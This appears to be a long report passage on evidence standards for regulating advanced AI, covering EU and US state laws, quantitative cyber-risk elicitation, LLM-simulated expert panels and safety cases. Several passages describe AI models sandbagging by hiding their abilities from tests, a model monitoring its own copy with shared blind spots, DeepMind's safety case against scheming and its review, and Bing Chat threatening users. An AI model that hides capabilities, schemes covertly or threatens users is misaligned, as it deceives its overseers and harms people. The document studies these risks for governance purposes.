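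A good argument for letting an expectation trigger precautions is that test scores reflect research done months earlier. If a company has doubled its pace and needs six months of data to confirm it, its models will by then have made as much progress as they used to make in a year. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes two, so it could take a long time to establish that the pace is really above two.

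The argument against relying on an undisclosed forecast is that outsiders cannot test it and that the company making it has incentives in both directions, since faster progress may attract investors but reaching the threshold means more work. In this case, a false alarm would do little harm. Anthropic's plans at the threshold include recording critical development work, using AI to look for dangerous behaviour by staff or models, and doing further security research. It does not promise to slow down, and it says it cannot commit alone to the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. An unpublished forecast is enough to justify better record-keeping, but a regulator who wanted to halt a company's research, or excuse it from a precaution, would need to see the forecast and know how accurate the company's earlier ones had been.

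### Europe asks for a justification

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations could pose a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm across the EU. A developer can contest this with "sufficiently substantiated arguments". Otherwise, it must test the model with up-to-date methods, including simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. The Act does not state how much evidence is enough.

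The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides more detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not follow the code has to show that it complies with the law in some other adequate way. Signatories model how each harm could come about and estimate its probability and severity, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate". They compare the result with acceptance criteria, which they must define in advance in terms of measurable capabilities, with a safety margin for uncertainty. They may proceed only if they find the risk acceptable.

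Each signatory sends the European Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Independent evaluators normally have to test the model too, except in some cases, such as when the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer therefore has to justify its decision, but it also writes the criteria for passing.

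The Commission can intervene on evidence short of proof. A scientific panel of independent experts may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents or test the model itself. If its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict or recall a model. These steps fit the virginiamycin judgment, in which the court required more than conjecture but less than conclusive evidence. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models only since August 2026, so nobody yet knows what it will accept as substantiated.

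### American states ask for disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risk and how much outsiders took part in the assessment. Anterola and colleagues note that both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by its outcome: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither law sets a probability above which that risk is unacceptable.

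SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general would have to prove a violation. In a dispute over wording like "not yet by a factor of 2", a court would first have to decide whether a statement about the speed of research is a statement about catastrophic risk.

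New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Later amendments removed this rule, which was vague but would have set a standard for safety itself.

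Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework could pass every year. Even so, an auditor who looked at the raw answers could have caught the miscounted survey response, and one who checked the logs could have noticed that the filters were off.

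| Law | Who has to show what | When is the evidence sufficient? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer justifies its decision; the Commission must substantiate its concern before requiring mitigation | When the risk meets criteria the developer has set | The AI Office, the scientific panel and outside evaluators |
| California SB 53 | The developer discloses its assessments; the state proves violations | No standard | State officials, after the fact |
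| New York RAISE Act | The same as in California | No standard | State officials, after the fact |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus an annual audit | No fixed level of acceptable risk | Independent auditors from 2028, and state officials |

None of these laws requires a developer to give reasonable assurance that its model is safe, as the builder of a reactor must. Supporters of these laws can argue that regulators do not yet know which evidence predicts harm, and that a fixed standard might soon be out of date. Disclosure also creates a record that regulators could use to write a better standard. But a company can comply fully with an American state law by publishing poor evidence that a dangerous model is safe, as long as it describes that evidence honestly.

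Three proposals in Congress would go further, though none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Such a requirement normally puts the burden of proof on the developer, as it does for a new medicine. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see evidence that Anthropic kept out of METR's published assessment. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

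### What the public tells regulators

A new federal regulator would usually have to publish its proposed rules and consider public comments. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied the evidence in such comments. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, used a language model to extract the citations, and checked its accuracy against comments they had annotated by hand.

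Comments to agencies from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Only individuals cited less than businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. These results don't fit the pattern that critics of the tobacco industry would expect, in which companies flood agencies with technical studies and so have the most citations.

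Much of the cited research was new, and about 42% of citations to research articles were to preprints, papers that had not been peer reviewed when the comment was submitted. By the time of the study, 43.5% of those preprints had appeared in a peer-reviewed publication, and some of the rest may have been too recent to have been published that way. Self-citation was common in every group, but 38 organisations accounted for 55% of it. When businesses cited their own work, 64% of the citations were to preprints, though that figure is based on only 117 citations.

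Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that industry captures regulators by supplying them with information. They suggest that businesses may call for "evidence-based" policy partly to delay it, since businesses offer so little evidence themselves. The citation counts cannot show motive, and a short comment with one good dataset may be more useful than a long one with 50 references. Companies can also influence officials in other ways, such as lobbying and testifying to Congress.

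Outsiders can cite only public information to an AI regulator. Universities can send an agency the best published research on how AI speeds up programming, but not Anthropic's internal forecasts. An agency that relies on public comments will receive those forecasts only if Anthropic chooses to include them, so it would need the legal power to demand them.

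## Can structured elicitation put defensible numbers on AI risk?

AI developers measure what a model can do and judge from that how dangerous it is, but they seldom write down the reasoning in between. In 2025 researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, began to set out that reasoning as a calculation, adapting the step-by-step approach of nuclear risk studies such as Rasmussen's. If the method works, it gives a regulator an estimate of harm in dollars or deaths to compare with a risk threshold.

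### From a test score to an expected loss

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Analysts choose a scenario, defined by an attacker, a target and a type of attack, and split it into steps. They estimate how often each step succeeds without AI, using incident records where these exist. For each step, they then pick a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for scoring AI models) that resembles the work involved. Experts estimate the step's chance of success if the attacker had a model that could reliably solve the benchmark's tasks only up to a given difficulty.

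The expected harm in a year is

*H* = *N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the harm from each success. If an attack has *k* steps that must all succeed, then

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₖ*,

where each *p* is the probability of completing that step given success in the earlier ones. The analysts calculate *H* with and without AI, and the difference is what AI adds. They also split *N* into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, because AI could both tempt more people to try and let each of them work faster.

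The experts estimate ranges using the IDEA protocol. A computer then runs the calculation thousands of times with values drawn from those ranges, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. This produces a spread of possible values for the average yearly loss. Readers can infer little about the worst year from that average, because an attack that costs $100 billion once a century produces the same average as losses of $1 billion every year. Murray and colleagues therefore recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

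Suppose that criminals attempt an attack 200 times a year, that it has five steps, and that each success costs the victim $2 million. If every step has a 0.5 probability of success, about 3.1% of attempts succeed and the expected loss is $12.5 million a year. If the probability is 0.6, the figures are 7.8% and $31 million. Few experts could say with confidence whether the probability for a single step is 0.5 or 0.6, but over five steps the difference multiplies the loss by 2.5. The SaferAI models also leave out the possibility that better odds would attract more attempts. If attempts doubled, the loss would be five times as high as in the first case.

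### When the errors point the same way

Independent errors in different steps partly cancel out. Suppose the experts say 0.5 for each of the five steps, while the true value of each is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. If the errors are independent, all five true values will be 0.6 in only one of 32 cases, and the average chance of a successful attack is still 3.1%.

Now suppose the experts misjudge something that affects every step, such as how well criminals use AI. The true values are then all 0.4 or all 0.6, and the chance of success is either 1.0% or 7.8%. The average rises to 4.4%, and the probability of the worst case rises from 1 in 32 to 1 in 2.

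The simulation deals with part of this problem. Each run takes all its factors from a single expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about every step produces a high total that the optimists do not dilute at each step. An error shared by the whole panel would still not show up in the spread. Murray and colleagues identify one likely source of such errors. Every estimate starts from a test score, so if an AI model hid its abilities, or the testers failed to bring them out, all the estimates would be too low. They expect that if a risk model included this possibility, its results would depend on it more than on any other factor.

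### Five hacking puzzles

The group had tried the central part of the method in a pilot that March. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) covered one step of an attack on a large American company, the creation and installation of malware. The researchers used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They picked five puzzles with times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, experts estimated the chance that criminals would succeed at this step if that puzzle was the hardest their AI model could solve. Professional forecasters had put the chance at 25% for criminals without AI.

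With the models of the time, the experts' estimates rose to 30–35%. With a model that had mastered Cybench, they rose to 40–65%.

These figures come from very few people. The organisers invited 20 experts, and nine attended the two-hour online workshop, which allowed 15 minutes per puzzle. Two left after the first hour and the organisers excluded two others who had misread the question, so the estimates for the harder puzzles came from five people. Participants saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some said the order had nudged them to raise their answer each time.

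The experts worked in two groups, and on the fourth puzzle the three remaining members of one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, while the two in the other both gave 33%. The first group thought a model that could solve such puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills, but the second thought real malware development was too messy for isolated puzzles to reveal much about it. If two groups differed this much on all five steps of an attack, their overall estimates would differ by a factor of about 17.

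Murray and colleagues conclude that writing more puzzles would not settle the disagreement. They recommend tests closer to the real task, such as uplift trials. The pilot helped show what the dispute was about, since both groups knew what the models could solve but disagreed about what that meant for crime.

### Nine attacks, one human panel

In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the full method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. The experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which alone required 50 estimates from each of them, followed by a discussion and a second round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five security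 specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, attackers with the best AI of autumn 2025 caused a higher expected loss than attackers without AI. In the models, losses were significantly larger once AI had mastered both benchmarks. The increase came mainly from more attacks in some scenarios, and from a higher chance of success or more damage per attack in others.

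The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Sonnet's rationale was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible. But its estimates also replaced some wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. Cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average even if the best guess stays the same, so at least part of the apparent fall probably came from the change in ranges.

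In the ransomware scenario, which both panels estimated, Sonnet's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were all 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. The human and simulated panels' estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in places.

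The human experts made mistakes too. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer whatever the AI could do. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and present the results as a starting point for criticism.

### Language models in place of experts

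A human panel takes months to organise, and a new AI model may come out before the panel finishes. Experts simulated by a language model would let an agency repeat an assessment whenever the evidence changed. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested how well simulated experts perform, although Fritz also co-authored the December models. Each simulated panel had five members with different professional backgrounds, all run on the same language model.

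The panels first predicted how an AI system would score on a security benchmark, given the scores of other systems. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while predicting the mean of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, the predictions became far worse, so they evidently depended on what the language models had learned about both. This is good evidence that language models can interpret test results, but weaker evidence about real attacks, because predicting one test score from similar scores is much easier than predicting how many criminals will attempt something new.

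Questions about real attacks had no known answers, so Lorenz and Fritz compared the simulated panels with human ones. On the pilot's malware question, GPT-5.1 differed from the more worried human group by an average of 5 points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. On the ransomware questions, the simulated panels matched the human medians well for probabilities but again diverged on counts. Opus 4.1's estimates of the increase were higher than the human experts', whereas Sonnet 4.5's earlier estimates had been lower, so an agency cannot correct simulated experts by adding a fixed amount.

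The researchers also repeated a study of melting ice sheets. Both simulated panels predicted about 65 millimetres of sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming, roughly half the human median of 120.

Simulated experts are least useful for showing how uncertain an estimate is. In the benchmark tests, their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases. Their variety is also mostly superficial, since five personas on one language model are closer to one expert answering five times than to five experts. On the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model were only 0.5 points apart after discussion, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.4 points.

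A simulated panel can still help an agency find ambiguous questions before human experts give up weeks of their time. Both panels gave oddly low figures for the size of ransom payments. Their written reasoning showed that most members had multiplied a typical payment of $550,000 by the 30% chance that a victim pays, when the question asked only for the size of the payment. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, ran it again and got answers much closer to the human ones.

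### A line for cyberattacks and none for biology

Anterola and colleagues, who compared the wording of companies' danger thresholds in July 2026, also tried to convert those thresholds into expected harm. They started with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to that cost.

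That figure rests on values that the team chose without an expert panel and called illustrative: the number of attacks, their chances of success and the effect of restricting access. The calculation also leaves out any help that AI gives defenders. Almost $50 billion of the total comes from phishing, business email fraud and ordinary malware, the area where the team considers AI defences most mature.

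The team is more confident in a weaker conclusion, that public access would add more than $1 billion in damage a year. California's law uses $1 billion as its threshold for a catastrophe. The conclusion holds across the whole range of estimates for cybercrime, but mainly because that threshold is so low. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, any tool that increased it by more than 0.2% would cross the threshold. The law also refers to a single incident, whereas the calculation adds up a year of mostly small crimes, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge.

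The threshold they propose is based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network and does not depend on the dollar figures. It requires stronger safeguards for any model that can complete the whole attack within a fixed computing budget. No model had done so before 2026. That April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10. To avoid acting on a fluke, the team would require the lower confidence bound on the success rate to be above zero. But under the statistical method they specify, one success puts the bound above zero, so a single lucky run would still trigger the safeguards. The test is easy to audit, but it measures a capability rather than the size of the risk.

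Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too limited to support any numerical threshold. Analysts of cybercrime can correct their estimates against records of breaches and losses. But there is almost no modern record of sophisticated biological attacks, so analysts have no observed rate of attempts, chance of success or number of deaths to compare with the experts' answers. Elicitation can make those answers more consistent, but it cannot show whether they are right.

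The team found no test that covered the whole process, remained difficult for current models and had results that outsiders had confirmed. The closest were Anthropic's uplift trials, in which Claude Opus 4 improved participants' protocols by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the published figures had no confidence intervals, so chance could explain both the rise and the fall.

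### Objections to the numbers

Missing base rates are also a problem for cybercrime, though a smaller one. Criminals do not publish their failures, and companies often hide successful attacks, so even the estimates without AI are partly guesswork. Supporters can reply that events will test some of the predictions. One of the December models implies that each ransomware group will carry out many more attacks once AI masters BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice.

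Omitted scenarios are harder to deal with. The SaferAI team selected nine of the 560 combinations allowed by its categories of attacker, target and method, favouring attacks that were already common. To keep the model simple, it also set the probability of unlisted routes within each scenario to zero. In the five-step example, including an overlooked, independent route with a 5% chance of success would raise the total probability from about 3% to about 8%, as would raising the probability of every step from 0.5 to 0.6.

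*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) proposes a different kind of analysis for AI. Engineers can divide a power station into parts with known failure rates, but nobody can do this with a neural network, and an AI system may cause harm in a way that no analyst has listed. The method therefore puts breadth ahead of detail. Assessors work through a long catalogue of a system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, means of acting on the world and possible areas of impact. They place the likelihood and severity of each danger in broad bands, such as one for each power of ten.

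Reporting risk in bands avoids implying that anyone can tell 3% from 8%. But if the regulator's limit lies inside a band, the assessment does not show which side of the limit the risk is on. A longer catalogue of dangers helps only with those that somebody can imagine.

Few experts understand both AI and the relevant danger, and many of them are connected to the research. One panellist in the malware pilot also co-wrote the study, and three others later co-wrote the December models. These connections need not have influenced their answers, but they make it harder to treat the studies as independent of each other. The pilot's organisers partly made up for this by publishing each expert's estimates and reasons without names, so an outsider can recalculate the result with any one panellist's estimates left out.

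Benchmarks go out of date within months. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench. By July 2026 the best models solved about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected it as so easy that it couldn't distinguish one model from another. The experts' estimates for Cybench can therefore no longer separate today's models, but a trial with those models could now test them. In March 2025 the pilot's figure of 40–65% was hypothetical, because it was for a model that had mastered Cybench.

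Critics also worry about false precision, because people can reuse a number without the warnings attached to it. Anterola and colleagues took success probabilities from the December ransomware model and applied them to a different attack, the takeover of a company's network, in which other steps seem to be the hardest. They labelled the result a placeholder and left it out of their dollar total, but a less careful reader might not have taken either precaution.

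Supporters answer that refusing to give numbers does not remove the guesswork. A company that calls a model "low risk" has made assumptions about how many people will misuse it, how often they will succeed and how much harm they will do. Those assumptions suffer from the same missing data and overlooked scenarios as numerical estimates, and often come from the company's own staff, but outsiders cannot see which one to challenge. Murray and colleagues add that a forecast of a "significant" increase in damage can almost never turn out wrong, unlike a forecast of a tenfold increase.

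A numerical risk estimate is easier to refute than a verbal one when somebody measures the damage each year, as with cybercrime, but hardly easier when the catastrophe has never happened. Publishing the whole calculation is still useful because critics can change one assumption and see how much the estimate changes, but that is little reason to trust the estimate.

### Comparisons that need less precision

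Some uses of these models do not require an accurate total. The first is finding the steps of an attack where help from AI would add the most harm. AI that raises the chance of success at the hardest step from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the expected harm, while AI that raises it at an easy step from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only an eighth. Evaluators should therefore concentrate on the steps where attackers usually fail. In biology, Anterola and colleagues found that most tests measure knowledge and planning, although the main obstacles are physical materials and practical skill. Researchers can use that finding to decide which tests to build next without estimating how many attacks will occur.

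Comparing safeguards is also easier than measuring total risk. If a safeguard halves the probability of one step, it halves the expected harm from that route however many times criminals try, so a regulator can rank two safeguards without knowing the number of attempts. The comparison fails if attackers can switch to another route. In the example with a second route, halving the chance of success on the first reduces the total only from about 8.0% to 6.5%. The analysts need to know which other routes exist, but even rough probabilities would show that blocking one is not enough.

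Ranking different risks is less reliable. The order stays correct if experts overestimate every scenario by the same factor, but the December study suggests that errors are seldom so uniform. Its simulated experts did much worse on quantities than on probabilities, and two scenarios fell partly because of how Sonnet stated its ranges. A regulator could reasonably prioritize a risk that comes out a hundred times larger than another under several panels and sets of assumptions. If the difference is only twofold, the order may depend on who answered the questions.

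## Which evidentiary standards could an AI regulator defend?

Regulators in the older fields work under conditions that an AI regulator would only partly share.

| | Nuclear power | Medicines | Pollution and chemicals | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries the burden of proof? | The company that wants a licence | The company that wants approval | Usually the agency | In American states, mostly the state; in the EU, the developer, under criteria it writes itself |
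| How soon does feedback arrive? | Within years for cracks and leaks, hardly ever for large accidents | Within months or years | After years or decades | Within days for common errors, perhaps never for a catastrophe |
| Can the regulator reverse its decision? | It can close a plant but not recall released radiation | Yes, for future patients | It can tighten a limit, but some damage lasts | It could withdraw a model that runs on the developer's servers, but not published weights |
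| How independent are the experts? | Mixed panels with declared interests, and outside reviewers | Often clinicians the company chose, with academic reviewers | Peers nominate them, but some judge their own research | Mostly the developer's staff, or outsiders who need its permission |
| What may judgement decide? | Quantities without adequate data, usually while other barriers remain | Long-term benefit and value for money | Safety factors and the size of health benefits | Whether a model is below the company's own danger level |

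Much of the older procedure doesn't depend on how the technology works, so an AI regulator could adopt that part unchanged. It could decide in advance when expert judgment may replace tests, require the experts to declare their interests, record each estimate with the reasons for it, and set a date to review the result.

Some safety practices from other industries are harder to apply to AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission could re-examine its pipe-break estimates after 20 years because American plants still had much the same pipes, while an estimate about an AI model may be out of date within months. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. AI developers can rarely offer such guarantees, because a model's inner workings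 come from training rather than an engineer's design. Defence in depth is also harder to copy, because a model that monitors another copy of itself may share that copy's blind spots.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has many uses, is hard to detect and changes quickly, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful.

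Nuclear oversight has also failed in ways that an AI agency could repeat. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research on Japan before the Fukushima accident, where the system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of awkward facts while maintaining formal compliance. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) reports that industry has captured nuclear regulators who were not separate enough from the people promoting the technology. An AI agency that depended on developers for staff, data and test results would run the same risk.

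The evidentiary standard an agency could defend also depends on the AI risk it is regulating. AI mistakes in a hospital's notes resemble the problems NICE handles, where feedback is quick and harm is limited, while an AI-assisted epidemic is closer to a reactor accident.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at preventing catastrophic harm from large AI models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Nearly everyone in the debate favors using evidence, but they disagree about what governments should do while it is missing.

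In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should wait to make new rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems, which decades of law already cover. He points out that many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet by 2024 companies had run far more powerful models for years with little effect on security threats. Badly designed rules can reduce security, as he thinks backdoors in encryption might. They could also delay useful products such as safer cars and help established companies capture their regulator.

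Casado had already warned a US Senate forum, in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), that alarm without data could produce misguided rules that stifle innovation. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that, as a venture capitalist, he has a bias and should not drive the conversation. The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), makes a similar argument about human extinction. He contrasts AI's certain and substantial benefits with a danger on which there is no consensus.

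Regulation could favor established companies if compliance costs the same whatever a company's size. A cost of $5 million a year would take 1% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million and half the revenue of one earning $10 million.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers, so a high bar for evidence leads governments to neglect some of them. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, and many have taken money from large technology companies. Nobody has data on a disaster that has not happened. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986,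 but nine successes rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 28%.

Casper and colleagues distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with their systems from process regulation, which governs how developers do it. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules immediately. Their 15 proposed measures include registering large models, admitting outside assessors, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. Without such duties, a company has a motive to stay ignorant. Lawyers commonly advise businesses not to write down dangers because the documents may surface in court.

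Casper and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is cost, and they reply that the leading developers had already promised to take the most burdensome steps, such as risk assessments. The second is that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later, and they reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers.

Casper and colleagues have the better argument on process rules. Nobody outside the companies can measure AI's marginal risk, as Casado asks, if the companies keep usage data and incidents to themselves. His account of minimal effects also predates the tests in which models broke into real organisations' systems. But Casper and colleagues treat the cost of registration as a little extra paperwork, and an independent risk assessment costs far more. Exempting small companies, as California largely does, addresses much of this problem. The demand for evidence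 before regulation is a stronger argument against bans and limits on release, because these can keep useful products from people.

Marginal risk is also an unreliable measure because it depends on the baseline. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that developers variously compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If each model is allowed to add 10% to the risk of the one before, ten models can raise the risk to 2.6 times its starting level through increases that each seem small.

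### Five standards and one suspicious model

A regulator that wants to go beyond reporting has to say what evidence is enough. Five standards have serious precedents.

| Standard | Precedent | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Observed harm or capability before any restriction | Workplace limits on chemicals after the Benzene case | Acting too late |
| Credible scientific support for serious harm, with a duty to review | Lead in petrol; provisional trade measures | Restricting something harmless and leaving the restriction in place |
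| A safety case from the developer, with independent review | Licensing in nuclear power and aviation | Accepting a tidy argument that leaves out a danger |
| A numerical risk threshold, met by elicited estimates | Accident limits in aviation and British nuclear power | Treating a panel's guess as a measurement |
| Staged release under conditional approval | NICE's managed access | Exposing early users to harm, or never withdrawing a failed product |

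Suppose a developer wants to offer a new model to the public through its own servers. The model scores well on virology exams, and the only evidence about novices is a trial with the same results as Active Site's, in which AI did not raise the share of people who completed the whole workflow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the full report on that trial, also found that for 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. The pooled estimate of uplift was 1.42, with an interval reaching up to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps with a typical task. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, there is about a 13% chance that AI more than doubles success on such a task. It is therefore reasonable to suspect serious uplift, but the trial has not shown it.

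### Waiting for observed harm

A regulator that requires observed harm or capability leaves the model alone, because no attack has occurred and the trial found no significant benefit. Supporters can say that this standard does not require any deaths, since a convincing laboratory result would be enough to act on. It also spares companies from restrictions that prove pointless, as Casado thinks restrictions on GPT-2 would have been.

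However, a developer that wants to avoid restrictions can gain from running weak tests, or none. Active Site's trial, for example, was too small to detect a doubling reliably. For some dangers, the first clear evidence might be an attack.

The regulator could deal with the first problem by requiring tests and setting their minimum size, but this would not help with the second. With these requirements, the standard is reasonable for harms that are frequent and recoverable, such as bad tax advice.

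### Acting on credible support, then looking again

Judges in the lead and virginiamycin cases let regulators act without proof as long as they had more than conjecture. By that test, the regulator could temporarily restrict the suspicious model. It would need a plausible account of how the harm could occur, data on at least one step in that account, and an answer to the contrary evidence, including the unchanged completion rate. A modest measure would fit this evidence best. The developer could keep its biology filters on, give the unfiltered version only to vetted laboratories, and pay for a larger trial.

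Critics fear that regulators will accept any alarm as "credible" if a scientist supports it, and that provisional rules will become permanent. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* also records the complaint that governments use precaution to disguise trade protection. They could restrict foreign AI models this way as easily as foreign fruit.

A regulator can answer much of this by stating, before it acts, what result would end the restriction. It might promise to lift the extra controls if the upper end of the interval for uplift fell below 2. With the same central estimate, that would take a trial at least three times as large, or about 470 people. The restriction should also lapse on a fixed date unless the regulator gives new reasons for renewing it.

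That date has to come soon, because developers had already released newer models by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026. Computer-based studies can provide some of the missing evidence. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on written, coding and agentic tasks with no laboratory work. But such a study cannot show whether people can carry out the procedures by hand.

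### A safety case that outsiders check

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the regulator requires one, the burden of proof moves to the developer and the same Active Site trial has the opposite effect. The trial could neither show nor rule out serious uplift, so the developer cannot argue that its model is unable to provide it. The developer could argue instead that its filters stop novices from getting that help, but the trial did not test this because its participants used models without such filters. The developer would have to supply the results of attacks on its filters and logs showing that they were switched on.

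How convincing can such an argument be? Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a fragment of a case about cyberattacks. It had seven parts, all of which had to hold. If the parts are independent and each deserves confidence *p*, confidence in the whole is *p*⁷. To reach 95%,

*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.993.

A more cautious method adds up the doubts, so that 7(1 − *p*) = 0.05, and gives almost the same answer. A full case with 50 parts would need about 99.9% confidence in each part to reach the same 95% overall. Barrett and colleagues also tried sample values of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 for the three claims that rested directly on evidence, with some further doubt about the links between claims. Confidence in the fragment was 0.2 when they multiplied the values and zero when they added the doubts.

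The calculated confidence in a claim rises if several arguments support it, provided the developer can show that they do not share an assumption. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible numbers but thought that trying could improve a safety case. They recommend bringing in outsiders to look for flaws.

Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro has had such a review. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. To do so, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and tests on proxy tasks suggested that this one fell short. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six people spent about a day a week on the argument for three months. They praised DeepMind for setting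 it out unusually clearly, but they found basic gaps:

- DeepMind had not defined "severe harm".
- The case covered "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
- It did not describe what behaviour would make the argument invalid.
- The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy the model.

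The reviewers also challenged the claim about stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes. Both events were accidents, and nobody had hidden anything. Accidents are weak evidence of how easily staff would catch deliberate sabotage, and Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe harm. Still, the CrowdStrike failure shows that one change through a trusted channel can cause severe harm without stealth.

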